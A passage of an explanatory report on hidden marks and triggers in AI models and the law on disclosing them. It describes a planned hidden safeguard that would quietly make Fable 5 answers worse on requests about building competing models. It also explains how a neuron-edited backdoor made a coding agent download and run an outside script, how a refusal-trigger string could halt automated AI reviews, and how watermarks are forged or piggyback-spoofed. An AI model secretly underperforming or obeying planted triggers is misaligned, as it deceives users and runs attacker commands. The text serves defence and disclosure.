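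That phrase could still matter if a program acts on it. "Sure" is one of the possible responses in Chain & Hash, the scheme that assigns phrases by hash function. If a company used a marked model to decide whether expense claims followed its rules, an employee who knew a trigger could paste it into a claim and might get "Sure" back. The attack might well fail, because the training puts only a few random tokens around each trigger and a claim form contains far more text. Owners can avoid the problem by planting responses that no program would treat as a decision, such as the name of a tree.

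In November 2026, Microsoft demonstrated Lazarus, a technique for hiding a backdoor in a coding agent that an attacker can later trigger. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the attacker edits the weights of fewer than ten neurons that rarely activate in normal use, without retraining the model.

In simplified form, a neuron reads the model's internal state at some point in the text, a list of numbers $h$, and adds something to it:

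$$h' = h + f(w\cdot h)\,v$$

The weights $w$ determine what the neuron responds to, $v$ is what it adds, and $f$ keeps the result near zero when the match is weak. The attacker picks a $w$ that matches the trigger and a very large $v$ that points towards one chosen token. When the trigger appears, that token's score rises far above the others. Each neuron can force one token, so the attacker can use several in a row to write out a command.

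TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test of a backdoor in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The agent was asked to repair a web server and worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, which triggered the backdoor, and the model wrote a command to download and run an outside script. The researcher, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, said Claude discovered much of the technique by itself after he asked it to investigate whether such a backdoor was possible.

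Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. They would first need to change the weights, for example through a stolen account or a compromised storage system. They could also attack through training data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets, as well as poisoned model files, can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can spot the edited weights when asked to look, but reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few, so a comparison can expose tampering that happened after release. It can't expose a trigger that the developer planted before release, for honest or malicious reasons, because the buyer has no earlier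 version to compare.

The precautions that Pogorelec lists work in either case because they limit what a triggered agent can do. An operator can run the agent's code in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, restrict its outgoing connections, and have a person approve risky commands.

Buyers can also try to remove triggers they haven't found. The Russian security site SecurityLab, in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (2026), described three new methods that in some tests cut the success rate of triggered attacks from almost 100% to between 0 and 10%. One works without the trigger or a clean copy of the model. The defender makes several copies of the model, trains each to respond to a different new trigger, and looks for internal components that change in every copy. The defender then suppresses those components and briefly retrains the model to restore its normal quality.

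A method like that would probably remove many legitimate identifiers too, since it doesn't depend on the content of the planted response. A cautious bank could then accidentally destroy the owner's evidence, and its cleaned model would look just like one a thief had cleaned to destroy that evidence.

### The test string that made Claude refuse

A documented string that made Claude stop responding, though unrelated to copying, shows what people do with a trigger once they know about it. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that Anthropic published the string so that developers could test how their programs handled a refusal. Since Claude 4, a safety classifier can interrupt an answer partway through without explanation, and programs need to handle that. The string let developers produce such an interruption without writing a prompt that broke the rules.

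Anyone could put the same string where Claude would read it. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr described adding it to every page of a blog to reduce spam written by language models. When Aphyr asked Claude about one of those pages, the service paused the chat and showed a message that its safety filters had flagged the chat. In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only when the page marked it as code, and Claude often read an older stored copy of a page instead of the current one.

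The string has more harmful uses than blocking a blog. Olejnik points out that an automated review of a document or source code could end before its checks ran if the string appeared in a comment or footer. Frichette adds that a program that resends the whole conversation each time would keep getting refusals until somebody removed the string. He also links to malware that uses the technique, so this trigger, unlike the planted identifiers, is known to have been misused outside the laboratory.

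By May 2026 Anthropic had changed its service so that the string no longer worked. It could do that for everyone at once because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls. A developer that has released a model's weights can't remove a trigger from copies that other people already have.

Developers who build on any model can also protect themselves by filtering known test strings out of documents from strangers and clearing the conversation after a refusal. A security review should count an interrupted check as a failed one, so that nobody can pass by stopping the reviewer.

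### Forging a watermark

The owner of a text watermark has to keep its key secret, but every marked answer reveals a little about the pattern. Someone who collects enough answers can learn to imitate it. A forger could then write false news that appears to come from a trusted model, or a dangerous recipe that appears to come from a provider whose model would have refused to write it.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, automated this for green-list watermarks. They collected answers from a watermarked model and counted which tokens followed which. A token $T$ that follows some context $c$ more often in marked text than in ordinary text is probably green there, so they gave it the score

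$$s(T,c)=\frac{1}{m}\min\left(\frac{p_{\text{marked}}(T\mid c)}{p_{\text{ordinary}}(T\mid c)},\;m\right)$$

where $m$ is a cap, and the score is zero if the ratio is below 1. Suppose "running" follows "was" in 4% of cases in the marked answers and 2% in ordinary text. The ratio is 2, and with a cap of 5 the score is 0.4. The forger adds a multiple of this score to the token's score in a model of their own, which then favours tokens that are probably green. With less than 50 dollars' worth of queries, the forgeries fooled the detector more than 80% of the time.

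A forger can also train a student model to reproduce the watermark. In the 2023 study *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, researchers trained a small model on answers from a watermarked Llama 2 and then gave it harmful requests. Its harmful answers carried the Llama model's watermark, with a typical p-value of 0.002.

An, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DITTO*, extracted the mark from the student. They compared the student's token scores before and after training, averaged the differences over many contexts so that the effects of subject matter largely cancelled out, and added the result to the scores of an unmarked model. A forger could therefore use radioactivity, which owners hope to use against distillers, to put an owner's mark on another model's text.

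Adding a watermark to an existing text without changing its meaning is harder, and it threatens individual authors more directly. A malicious editor could add a watermark to a journalist's article and then claim that an AI wrote it. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *RLSpoofer*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to do this from only 100 pairs of unmarked and marked text, which took about an hour and a half on four graphics cards. Against a scheme called PF, 62% of the model's rewrites kept their meaning and passed as watermarked. DITTO did badly in the same study. With the smallest attacking model, it succeeded against a green list in only 1% of cases, mostly because it lost the original meaning.

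Results for the same attack also vary widely between studies. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2024 method with an improved version that chooses which preceding words to consider at each step. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2024 method with DE-MARK, which queries the watermarked model about particular tokens.

| Study | What the forger had | Forgeries that the detector accepted |
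|---|---|---|
| Jovanović and colleagues | Queries costing under 50 dollars | Over 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues, improved method | 10,000 marked texts | 36–48% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 method | 10,000 marked texts | 6–19% |
| Huang and colleagues, PF watermark | 100 pairs of texts | 62%, counting only rewrites that kept their meaning |
| Li and colleagues, DE-MARK | Queries and token probabilities | 98–100% |
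| Li and colleagues, 2024 method | Samples of text only | 0–1% |

All the figures except those in the PF row are for green lists. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used fewer samples than the 2024 method calls for, and Li and colleagues ran only 100 forgeries per setting. DE-MARK had access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't offer. Only 47–64% of its forgeries both fooled the detector and met an automatic quality standard. These experiments show that forgery is possible, but not how often it would succeed against a particular commercial watermark.

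Green lists may also be easier to forge than the watermarks companies use. Zhang and colleagues tried their improved method on Google's SynthID, and on one set of prompts the forgeries had an average detection score of 0.505. Text without a mark scores about 0.5, and genuine marked text averaged 0.584.

Marks that depend on few preceding tokens are the easiest for student models to learn, which helps an owner catch distillers, but they are also the easiest for a forger to learn. Using more preceding tokens makes forgery harder, although Jovanović and colleagues forged a mark that used three.

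Someone who wants to frame an innocent model would need to get a lot of marked text into its training data, because the owner tests answers that the suspect model itself produces. This seems feasible against a small developer that collects most of its material from one public forum, and very difficult against a company that trains on much of the web. Nobody has reported an attempt. A developer can protect itself by recording where its training data came from, and an owner can check whether the suspect model learned from answers the owner actually sold.

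### Changing a genuine marked text

An attacker can exploit a watermark without learning it by making a few changes to a real answer. In this attack, which researchers call piggyback spoofing, the attacker takes a watermarked text and inserts an insult or changes "safe" to "unsafe". *DualGuard* (2025) notes that the watermark often survives these edits and then serves as misleading evidence that the provider's model wrote the harmful part.

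Take an answer of 500 tokens, 400 of them green, where chance predicts 250. Its z-score is about 13.4. If somebody inserts 50 tokens of abuse, half of which happen to be green, the text has 425 green tokens out of 550, and

$$z=\frac{425-275}{\sqrt{550\times 0.25}}\approx 12.8$$

The detector still gives a nearly certain result, which is justified because the model wrote most of the text. But that result doesn't show that the model wrote all of it.

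A watermark that survives editing helps catch people who try to remove it, but it also makes this attack easy. As a defense, researchers have proposed watermarks that depend on the meaning of a passage. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) mentions one trained to react to changes of meaning but not to harmless rewording. A provider could also keep its answers and check whether it ever produced the disputed sentence, though this would give its customers somewhat less privacy.

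Some watermarks encode which customer received an answer. Jovanović and colleagues warned that a forger could use such a watermark to incriminate a particular user. This risk is enough reason to treat a watermark as grounds for an investigation rather than as proof.

Public access to the detector would let an accused author check the evidence, but it would also let a forger test each attempt until one passes. A provider could limit the number of checks, or let an independent body run the detector for people in a dispute.

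### Traits that a student picks up unseen

A student model can inherit more than watermarks from its teacher. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers, then train a student on the rest. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "owl".

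At a few points in a number sequence, a teacher model that prefers owls would produce a different digit from one that prefers cats. A human reader could not spot these points, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the effect.

How often this happens in practice is in dispute. Many developers adapt a model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adjustment to them. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the adjustment can change each table of weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, full training changes almost 17 million values, while a rank-1 adjustment trains 8,192.

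Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at middle LoRA ranks, vanished with full training, and depended on the surrounding prompt. They trained one student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same prompt, 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals mentioned wolves. With an empty prompt, only 13.0% did, close to the 8.9% baseline. They concluded that the effect was too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

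Feng and colleagues disagree about the cause. When they adjusted the training speed separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as rank increased. With about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully trained one 3%. Full training could also pass on the preference, but only with far more data. They suspect that training a student with little freedom to change produces one simple adjustment that accounts for many of the numbers at once, and that a preference for cats happens to be such an adjustment.

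The fragility that Nief and colleagues found is also only partly reassuring. A trait that appears under one prompt and disappears under another behaves much like a backdoor, and anyone who tests the student with the wrong prompt will miss it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that researchers have also passed on actual backdoors this way.

An owner might want to use this as a mark because a distiller can't filter out what nobody can see, but it usually works best when the teacher and student started from the same base model, which a commercial rival's student normally hasn't. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals transferred between the Qwen and OLMo model families and found no transfer in either direction. An OLMo student trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher that preferred dogs chose the dog 13.2% of the time,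 compared with 11.9% before training.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), however, found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, though sometimes in only one direction. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. A mark of this kind could therefore appear in a rival's model, but on present evidence an owner couldn't rely on this.

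A hidden mark is more likely to turn up where the owner doesn't want it. If a developer plants a habit or trigger in a large model and distils that model into smaller ones from the same family, some of the mark may pass into the small models, and then into models that customers train on them with permission. An owner who later found the mark in a customer's model might accuse the wrong company. An attacker could also exploit this effect by publishing a useful, harmless-looking dataset that carries a backdoor. Both risks are extrapolated from laboratory experiments.

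An owner can reduce the first danger by generating training data with a version of the model from before the identifier was added. People who train on other models' answers can start from a different base model, but they can't rely on reading the data to catch the problem. They also can't assume that small, restrained updates are safer, because these strengthened the effect in experiments by Feng and colleagues. The researchers recommend testing a student model with everyday requests as well as direct questions. Many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but still included the teacher's favourite animal in their stories.

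### Software that can read files and run commands

Hidden behaviour in a model is dangerous mainly when a program acts on the resulting output. Coding tools such as Claude Code do this, and any hidden function in such a tool runs with the tool's permission to read files and run commands. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that function may gain the same permission, and the customer's security staff can't review a function they don't know about.

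The date marker in Claude Code was a poor target because it only compared a few settings and changed some punctuation. Outsiders could do more with a documented feature of the program. Santilli, in *The Repository That Tracks Everything You Ask Claude*, found that a settings file in a project folder could add headers (labelled fields in a web request) to everything Claude Code sent to its server. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project and worked on it with Claude Code would send the stranger's label with every request.

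Santilli tested this on version 2.1.12 with a server on his own machine, which received the added headers and the user's access key. The server could capture the key because the same settings file also changed where Claude Code sent its requests. An attacker who can redirect the traffic already gets the questions, the code and the key, so an extra label adds very little.

Santilli was more worried about the less noticeable version, in which the requests still go to Anthropic and everything appears to work. But the connection is encrypted, so the attacker can't read the label without access to a point where the traffic is readable, such as a company's proxy server or its logs. The title of his article therefore overstates what an attacker can do with the header alone. The header would be most useful to a spy who already had a company's logs and wanted to know which entries came from people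 working on a certain project.

Anthropic replied, "We do not consider this a security vulnerability under our threat model". It reasoned that the user has to start the program in an untrusted folder and accept a warning about the risks. This is a fair answer for people who see the warning, since a project they have agreed to trust could do worse things than add a header, but it is weak for users of the program's non-interactive mode, which, according to Santilli, applies the settings without showing the warning.

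He suggested that Anthropic ignore custom headers in project files, or at least allow only safe ones and ask the user first. Users can check a project's settings for these headers before opening it, or open unfamiliar projects in a container, an isolated environment with no access to the rest of the machine.

Santilli demonstrated the header trick but reported no real attack with it. Attackers have used project folders to do more harm. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes Miasma, a self-copying program that tools such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor could start when a developer merely opened an infected project. On 5 June 2026, after a developer opened an infected project in the editor VS Code, 73 of Microsoft's code repositories went offline within 105 seconds. Miasma didn't depend on any hidden mark, but it shows why security staff want to know everything a coding tool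 does when it starts.

### When hidden anti-copying software did help malware

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs that installed software when a customer played them on a Windows computer. The program, called XCP, limited how many copies the customer could make. To stop people from removing it, XCP also changed Windows so that users and most security programs could not see any file whose name began with a certain short prefix.

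Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert who was later first author on the Chain & Hash paper, found XCP on his own computer and published his analysis on 31 October 2005. Within two weeks, malware writers were giving their files the same prefix so that XCP would hide them on any computer where a customer had played one of the discs. Players of the online game World of Warcraft did the same to hide cheating software.

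Sony BMG's first remedy, a web-based removal tool, made things worse. Researchers at Princeton University found that it left behind a component that would let any website run code on the customer's computer. The company recalled the discs in November.

Malware writers exploited Sony BMG's cloak rather than its limit on copying, because the cloak hid any file with the right name, whoever had put it there. The marker in Claude Code hid only itself, so it gave outsiders nothing comparable to exploit. The same is true of an identifier that makes a model print one odd phrase. An AI company would come much closer to repeating Sony BMG's mistake if it built a hidden function that accepted outside commands or hid files from the user.

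The US Federal Trade Commission accused Sony BMG of installing the software without adequate notice or consent and exposing customers to security risks. In a settlement announced in January 2007, the company agreed to clearly disclose copying limits on its packaging, get consent before installing such software, and stop hiding it from users. The company also had to provide a working way to remove the software, exchange the affected discs, and pay up to $150 towards repairs for customers who had damaged their computers trying to remove it.

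## What must owners disclose about hidden marks, and what do they disclose?

The terms Sony BMG accepted in 2007 bound only that company. AI companies have to follow general rules about marking AI output, reading data from people's devices and misleading customers. Legislators didn't write these rules with model copying in mind, and the requirements differ greatly from one kind of mark to another. For example, the EU now requires a watermark in generated text, but the marker in Claude Code may have been unlawful there without the user's consent.

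### The watermark that EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*).

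A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. It exempts texts of under 200 tokens, which are too short for a detector to work reliably. About 190 companies signed it in July, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, according to The AI Report. PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* reports a December deadline for older models and says the code's rule on interoperable detectors applies from 2 February 2027.

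Anthropic has been fairly open about how it complies. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* promises watermarks from the first day in every Claude model launched in the EU since 2 August. Anthropic has also added them to several earlier models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. The watermarks apply worldwide, although the Act doesn't require that. Anthropic says it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit them by region.

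Anthropic at first called the watermark imperceptible without explaining how it worked, and United Nations University guessed that it used a green list. On 14 August Anthropic disclosed that the watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. A secret key and "a few words that come before" determine the random choice of each next word. Anthropic also told users that the watermark contains no information about the person, organisation or chat behind a text.

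The key and the exact number of preceding words stay secret, and access to the detector is limited. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations can apply for access, as can businesses that have to check their own Claude output.

Anthropic says its watermark is meant to comply with the AI Act and give people useful context about where content comes from. It doesn't mention catching copiers on either of its pages, and the watermark might not be much use for that. Pan and colleagues couldn't find SynthID-Text's trace in a student model once the watermark depended on two preceding tokens, though a newer test by Chang and colleagues detected some student models trained on text with other watermarks that depended on longer windows of tokens. If Anthropic did look for its watermark in a rival's model without disclosing the search, honest customers would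 have little to complain about, because the search would reveal nothing about them and wouldn't change the answers they get.

Anthropic warns that a positive result can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, but the people who act on the result may never see that warning. United Nations University doubts that a professor or hiring manager will read the help pages first, and Article 50(2) doesn't require the provider to show them the warning.

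People who publish AI text have a separate, narrower duty to tell readers that it is AI-generated. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, this duty generally applies only to text published to inform the public about certain matters of public interest, and it no longer applies once a person legally responsible for the publication has genuinely reviewed the text.

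The companies that signed the code differ in how open they are about marking text. Google has published the algorithm behind the watermark in Gemini's answers. OpenAI has outlined how it will comply, but it has so far focused on marking images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

### What customers can find out about detection

Providers are clearest about what they forbid. Anthropic's usage policy bans distilling Claude, and its consumer terms forbid using Claude to build competing products, according to *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* by the critic mkotlikov. OpenAI's terms of use and Google's terms for the Gemini API have contained similar bans on competing models for years, so distillers can hardly claim they didn't know the rules.

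Owners disclose less about how they enforce their rules against copying. In February, Anthropic announced that it had built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting systems" for its traffic (The Hacker News, 2026). Google had announced a few weeks earlier that it had disrupted distillation attacks, and OpenAI described its bans and technical fixes in September. The companies named the kinds of defence they use and withheld the thresholds, which is reasonable, but they also didn't say how many honest accounts they had flagged.

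Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024) already listed "time zone setting" among the data that a device sends automatically, and gave preventing fraud, abuse and violations of its usage rules as a purpose. A careful reader could conclude that Anthropic might use their time zone to prevent abuse, but not that a program would compare their gateway's address with a list of Chinese companies. The closest term in the policy is "connection information", which is too broad to indicate such a check.

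ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared Anthropic's policy before and after its latest revision. The new version, which took effect on 8 July, a week after Anthropic removed the marker, added third-party services to the description of usage data. While the marker ran, the policy mentioned third-party applications mainly as a possible source of a user's inputs, and linked sites as places that collect data for themselves. This timing weakens one Hacker News commenter's argument that users agreed to the marker because the policy mentions third-party services.

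The policy also excluded data that Anthropic handled on behalf of business customers, and referred those customers' employees to their employer's privacy policy. An employer who had never heard of the marker couldn't have disclosed it there.

Anthropic's *Data usage* page for Claude Code is much more detailed, but it doesn't mention the marker. It explains that the program logs operational measurements such as speed, reliability and patterns of use, and that users can opt out with DISABLE_TELEMETRY. A table lists what the program sends by default with each cloud provider. One edition of the page refers to version 2.1.126, which already contained the marker, so Anthropic was updating the page while the marker ran.

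The documentation does describe another check on hostnames. Before Claude Code opens a web page, it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic, which compares it with a blocklist of unsafe sites. The documentation says that the program sends only the hostname, not the full address, and stores each result for five minutes. It also says that the check runs even when a user has switched off other non-essential traffic, names the setting that disables the check, and explains the risk of disabling it.

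This check gives Anthropic more information than the marker did, because it transmits the hostname itself, while the marker transmitted only whether a hostname was on a list. Yet the check caused no comparable outcry. Its purpose, protecting the user, is easier to like. Anthropic also documented the check, which must have helped, so it evidently knew how to disclose this kind of function.

### Reading a time zone and a gateway address

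In the EU, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires a company to get a user's informed consent before storing information on the user's device or accessing information already stored there. The directive makes exceptions for transmitting a communication and for whatever is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested.

The EU's Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that this rule, which most people know from cookie banners, applies whether or not the information is personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers in its Guidelines 2/2023 that the rule also covers software that works something out on the device and sends back the result. Anelitics' *Why Cookieless is Not Consentless* (2026), a vendor's article, applies the guidelines to web scripts that read a browser's language or screen width.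 A program that reads a time zone does something very similar.

Claude Code needs a gateway's address to send requests through it, and the local time zone to give the model the right date. The exceptions very probably cover those uses. But Claude Code also used both facts in the marker, to give Anthropic information about the user. The user's request would have worked without the marker. On that reasoning, Anthropic needed consent from the user in Berlin whose router was on the list.

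Anthropic could reply that keeping resellers out is part of providing a secure service. But Akamai's *Compliance Through Privacy by Design* accepts a stricter rule, even though Akamai sells security services and would gain from a looser one. It says companies can need consent to use device data against fraud, particularly when many online services share one fraud-prevention provider. Anthropic was protecting only its own service, so it has a somewhat better case than companies that share a provider. These arguments come from guidance and vendors' papers, and there is no publicly known ruling on a marker like this one.

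The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when information relates to an identifiable person. The marker's three bits don't identify anyone on their own, but if Anthropic linked them to the account that sent the request, it was almost certainly handling personal data.

Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company that collects such data to tell people its purposes and legal basis. The law doesn't always require consent. Preventing fraud can count as a legitimate interest, the basis Anthropic's 2024 policy gave for preventing abuse. But a company relying on a legitimate interest must still inform people. They have a right to object, which they can't exercise if they don't know their data is being used.

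Anthropic could probably have satisfied this duty with a sentence stating that Claude Code checks whether requests pass through unauthorised resellers and reports the result. It wouldn't have had to publish its list of domains. It's less certain whether the general wording about time zones and abuse was enough by itself. Under European regulators' guidance on transparency, a company's use of personal data shouldn't surprise people later, and the marker surprised even professional software developers.

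The engineer in Shanghai is in a weaker position than the user in Berlin. Anthropic's 2024 policy made its Irish company responsible for data about people in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, and its American company responsible for data about everyone else. The engineer would probably have to rely on Chinese law.

The United States has no general federal rule requiring a program to get consent before it reads a time zone. The Federal Trade Commission can, however, act against deception, meaning a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company may still be deceiving consumers if it discloses the details only deep in a contract. In 2009 the FTC accused the retailer Sears of deception because it had disclosed the full extent of a tracking program only in a long licence agreement. Sears settled, so the case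 shows how the FTC interprets deception, but no court ruled on the claim.

The most awkward evidence against Anthropic here is its own documentation, which told users how to opt out of telemetry, a setting the marker apparently ignored. Anthropic could answer that the page described measurements sent over a separate connection, whereas the marker travelled inside the request. That is literally correct, but few users would have understood the opt-out so narrowly. The FTC would have more trouble showing that the omission mattered to customers' decisions, because the marker carried only three bits about a gateway and a clock, far less than the bank statements and prescription records that, according to the FTC, Sears' program could track.

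There is no publicly known European or American inquiry into the marker. The closest is a complaint in Malta, which appears to concern Claude Desktop, another Anthropic program. According to That Privacy Guy, a privacy consultant's site, the Maltese regulator passed the GDPR part of the complaint to Ireland and replied that its own ePrivacy powers covered only companies established in Malta. The consultant considers that reply the dangerous step. The concern is reasonable, because the ePrivacy Directive lacks the GDPR's system for handing a case to a lead regulator, so a user could have a right that no nearby authority will enforce.

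Two other documents look more official than they are. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* is an AI-generated entry in an incident database, and its stated reason for calling the marker an incident describes an unrelated workplace dispute. *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, by the Chinese security firm Antiy, compares Anthropic's products with their privacy terms and confirms that Claude Code uploaded time-zone information in hidden form. It is better evidence of what Claude Code did than the OECD entry, but a security firm can't decide whether that was legal.

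### The hidden limit on Fable 5

Three weeks before the marker became public, Anthropic had announced a hidden measure but planned to conceal each use of it. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a long technical document published on 9 June, described a safeguard against people who used the model to help build competing ones. The safeguard would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about subjects such as training infrastructure or AI chip design.

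The developer Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes Anthropic as saying that its safeguard against building competing models would "not be visible to the user". Users would be able to see its safeguards for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. An engineer working on a training pipeline might therefore get a worse answer and assume that Fable 5 wasn't good at the task.

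The statement was on page 13 of a 319-page card, but readers found it at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called it "shockingly hostile". Anthropic reversed the decision within two days and apologised. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an earlier version described the original safeguards.

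Anthropic also explained why it had wanted secrecy, in a statement reproduced in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. The company could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the card, makes the same argument more strongly. If users see each time the classifier flags them, they can keep rewording a request until it passes. The provider then has to block a wider range of requests to catch the same people, so it also blocks more requests from honest customers.

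This is a better argument for secrecy than a company's dislike of publicity, because honest users share the benefit. But its strength depends on how much hiding the flag slows probing. The university group described earlier could check 50 grades and notice a 10% loss of accuracy about three times in four. A distiller could do the same with 50 problems with known answers for each wording it tested. Testing 100 wordings would then take about 5,000 requests against a hidden safeguard, compared with 100 against a visible one. That would discourage a curious individual but hardly deter an operation like the one Anthropic attributed to MiniMax, which made over 13 million exchanges.

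A customer who pays full price for an answer the provider deliberately made worse would also have a stronger deception claim than anyone had over the marker, because customers pay for the quality of the answers. A general warning in the system card would help the provider's defence, but it might not help much if it appears on page 13.

Anthropic now sends flagged requests to its older Opus 4.8 model and tells the user. On the API, it refuses them instead and gives a reason. Even so, the notice of a switch can be easy to miss. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the text of the answer, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

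In its apology, Anthropic told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." Three months later, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised companies to alter the answers they give suspected distillers without telling those users. Anthropic can't follow that advice if it applies its principle to distillation.

### Which marks still work when the method is public

The usual defence of hidden marks is that people will evade any mark they know about. Cryptography's standard reply dates from 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the equipment, as long as the key remained secret. Anthropic's text watermark follows this principle. Google published the method years ago, but a reader still can't recognise a marked text without the key.

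Applying Kerckhoffs' principle would not have made the marker in Claude Code reliable. Anthropic could have encrypted the three bits so that only its own servers could read them, and a gateway operator would have seen only random characters. But the marker depended on a time zone and an address that the user controls. Anyone who read the code could still have changed them before encryption, and a gateway could still have deleted the whole field.

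Other marks fall somewhere in between:

| Mark | What the owner can publish | What has to stay secret | What a copier gains from the published part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | The algorithm and the models that use it | The key | A reason to paraphrase the answers |
| Planted identifier | The scheme and a dated commitment | Triggers not yet used | A reason to clean the model |
| Marker in the client | That the program reports how it connects | The exact signal, for as long as nobody reads the code | A reason to read the code |
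| Traffic monitoring | The data collected and the purpose | Thresholds and combinations of signals | Very little it couldn't guess |
| Altered answers | That the provider sometimes alters them | Which accounts get them | A reason to test the answers |

A secret key prevents false claims better than it prevents removal. Nasery and colleagues defeated most planted identifiers without the owner's secret, and Pan and colleagues removed green-list watermarks without the key. An owner who publishes a marking method therefore helps copiers somewhat, because they learn that a mark exists and what kind it is.

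Keeping the method secret, however, adds only a little protection. A serious copier will already have read the research and may clean everything as a precaution, though this costs money and can make the copy worse. Openness also helps the owner, because a court is more likely to accept a test that outside experts have examined. The EU's code already obliges its signatories to be open about watermarks.

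### What a disclosed marker would look like

Anthropic could have modeled the marker on its documented hostname check. Claude Code would have added a labelled field to each request with three entries: whether the gateway's address was on a list of suspected resellers, whether it contained certain keywords, and whether the computer's clock was on Chinese time. The documentation would have given the purpose, how long Anthropic kept the result, and whether users could opt out. The list could have stayed on Anthropic's servers if the program sent the hostname there for comparison, but Anthropic would then also have learned the names of honest companies' private gateways.

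An opt-out is difficult because the resellers would be the first to use it. Akamai's paper raises the same problem for fraud prevention. Anthropic could offer no opt-out and say so plainly, although under Article 5(3) it might then have to show that the field was strictly necessary. Or it could let people opt out and rely on its other checks for their accounts, but to be fair, it couldn't treat opting out as a sign of guilt.

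The release notes would need only one line, such as "Requests sent through a custom address now include information about the connection, to help detect unauthorised resale." That disclosure would have warned resellers in April instead of at the end of June. They might have stripped the field within days, and Anthropic would then have lost up to three months of data. Anthropic has never published what it learned in that time, so outsiders cannot judge whether the loss would have mattered.

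Notifying the people a provider flags matters more than any of this, because they are the ones a false alarm harms. A notice could state the rule the provider thinks the customer broke, the restriction and how long it lasts, without revealing the signal that triggered the flag. Anthropic already returns a reason when Fable 5 refuses a flagged request. If an immediate notice would ruin an investigation, the provider could delay it for a fixed period, such as 30 days.

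A flagged customer currently has little contractual protection. According to ConductAtlas's summary, Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 allow the company to suspend API access without liability when it finds a security or compliance problem, and require binding arbitration for disputes. Anthropic states in its privacy policy that it doesn't make decisions with significant effects on people by automated means alone. If that covers suspended accounts, somebody at Anthropic already reviews them, and an appeal would mostly require that person, or preferably a colleague, to hear from the customer.

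The university group could then show its exam papers, and the user in Berlin could explain why he used a listed router. Distillers would appeal too, with invented employers and research projects, so the reviewer would need evidence that is harder to fake, such as a reply from the university's email domain. Successful appeals would also give the provider a minimum error rate for its flags, which it can't get from traffic records. If 1,000 flagged accounts received a notice and 200 proved their innocence, at least a fifth of those flags were wrong. The provider could publish that figure without revealing how it found the accounts.
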